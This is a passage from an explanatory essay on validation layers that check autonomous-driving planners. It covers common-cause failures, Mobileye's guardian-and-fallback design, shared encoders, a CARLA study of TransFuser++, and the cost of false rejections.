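For a planner that misses one hazard in 1,000, this gives:

| Planner's misses with a common cause | Layer otherwise misses 1 in 100 | Layer otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Once a tenth of the misses have a common cause, making the layer ten times better gains almost nothing. The manufacturer would do better to give the layer a different kind of sensor.

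Mobileye applies the same principle to three systems. A primary system predicts, for instance, where the lane is. A guardian checks whether the prediction is valid, and if the guardian rejects it, the car uses a fallback system's prediction. Suppose each system fails independently with probability ε. The final answer is wrong if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, which has probability ε². It is also wrong if the fallback is wrong and the guardian has rejected the primary's prediction, whether correctly or incorrectly. Each of those two cases has probability ε²(1 − ε). The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same error rate as a majority vote among three systems. If ε is one in 1,000, the total is about three in a million, but a common cause of failure raises it, just as it does for two systems.

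An assessor can measure how often both systems miss the same hazard by collecting hazards that the planner missed and counting how many the perception layer also missed. If the layer catches all of 300 such hazards, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of the hazards the planner misses. If the planner misses one hazard in 1,000, the assessor needs about 300,000 hazards to find those 300.

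### Shared cameras and shared encoders

Shared sensors are the most obvious common cause of failure. A second software stack doesn't help if both stacks depend on a camera blinded by glare, whereas Mobileye's radar and lidar subsystem could still detect a stationary lorry. In the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a validation layer using the same cameras would probably have failed too. Using different sensors doesn't remove every common cause, because networks trained on similar recordings may all fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

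A planner and its checker can also share an encoder. DrivoR's scorer, for example, can reject a path, but if the encoder has dropped the standing car, the scorer has no basis for doing so. According to the December post, the decoder that generates paths in Waymo's system also produces signals for validating them. Waymo calls the onboard layer independent, but neither post explains whether that layer has its own encoder.

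A shared encoder does less harm if most faults occur after encoding. In Seyam and colleagues' test, DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0% of all runs, but crashes in which its detector had also missed the other vehicle made up only 1.2% of all runs. A validation layer that read DiffusionDrive's own boxes could therefore have received a box for the vehicle in nearly all the crashes, though not always early enough. A perception-free planner outputs no boxes to count, so its developers would first have to find out how often the encoder loses an object altogether, for example by using edited images.

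### A layer that prevents crashes and causes others

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested a validation layer in CARLA. The planner was TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser. In all 160 scenarios, another vehicle ran a red light. The layer surrounds each detected object with a zone of risk, with the highest risk at the object's centre. It adds risk for crossing certain lines, leaving the road or entering a junction without right of way. If the total exceeds 0.7 anywhere along the planned path, a conventional planner takes over and looks for a less risky one.

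| Crashes in 160 scenarios | Other vehicle | Trees or fences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| TransFuser++ with the validation layer | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| TransFuser v6 alone | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The layer prevented most of the collisions with the other vehicle, but it also caused seven crashes that didn't happen with the planner alone. In those runs, the conventional planner steered away from the vehicle more sharply than the car could turn, and the car left the road. The safety benefit of a validation layer therefore depends on the path the car follows after a rejection.

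TransFuser v6, the newer planner by Nguyen and colleagues, had fewer crashes in total without any checking layer. In this test, better training reduced crashes at least as much as checking did, although Janssen and colleagues didn't try the two together.

Janssen and colleagues' layer also had advantages it wouldn't have on a road. It took its boxes from TransFuser++'s own auxiliary perception head, but the simulator supplied the true speeds and the map and identified the ambulances. The whole system also ran slower than real time. Their reported 89% reduction in vehicle collisions is therefore closer to an upper limit for this design than to what a car could achieve today.

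### False rejections and the return of the object list

Most paths are safe, so even a very accurate checking layer can reject many of them. Suppose a planner proposes ten paths a second and the layer wrongly rejects one safe path in a million. That makes about one false rejection every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about 1,100 false rejections a day, and each one may make a car brake hard in front of following traffic.

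More sensors can make this worse. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said at the CES technology fair that unnecessary braking becomes about three times as frequent if a camera, a radar and a lidar cover the same area and any one of them can make the car brake (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, 2025). A majority vote would avoid this when the choice is between braking and not braking, but not when three systems each place the lane slightly differently, because no two of them agree. Mobileye designed its guardian and fallback for such cases.

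Some false rejections come from the rules, however good the sensors are. Janssen and colleagues' layer assigns a risk of 3 to driving in the oncoming lane, far above the limit of 0.7, so it would reject the path around Elluswamy's puddle. On a road with one lane in each direction, it would also reject a safe path around the standing car. Entering a junction on red has a risk of up to 4. The rules include special provision for ambulances but not for police officers, so the layer would overrule the planner if it followed the officer's signal to drive through.

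The validation layer can bring back the fixed object list that the developers removed from the planner. The list does less harm there than as the planner's only input. If it has no entry for fallen branches, the layer accepts a path over a branch, but it also accepts the path of a planner that has learned to drive around it. Omissions from the list change the car's path only when they make the layer wrongly reject a path. The need for perception labels also returns, at least if the layer relies on a learned detector, which may need newly labelled images when the cameras change.

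Using a more detailed interpretation of the scene would reduce the validation layer's false rejections, but it could also make the layer less independent of the planner. Waymo uses a vision-language model to interpret police officers' hand signals. If an officer waves the car through a red light, a validation layer that can't take the signal into account may reject the correct path. If the layer gets its interpretation from the same model as the planner, a misread gesture will cause errors in both.
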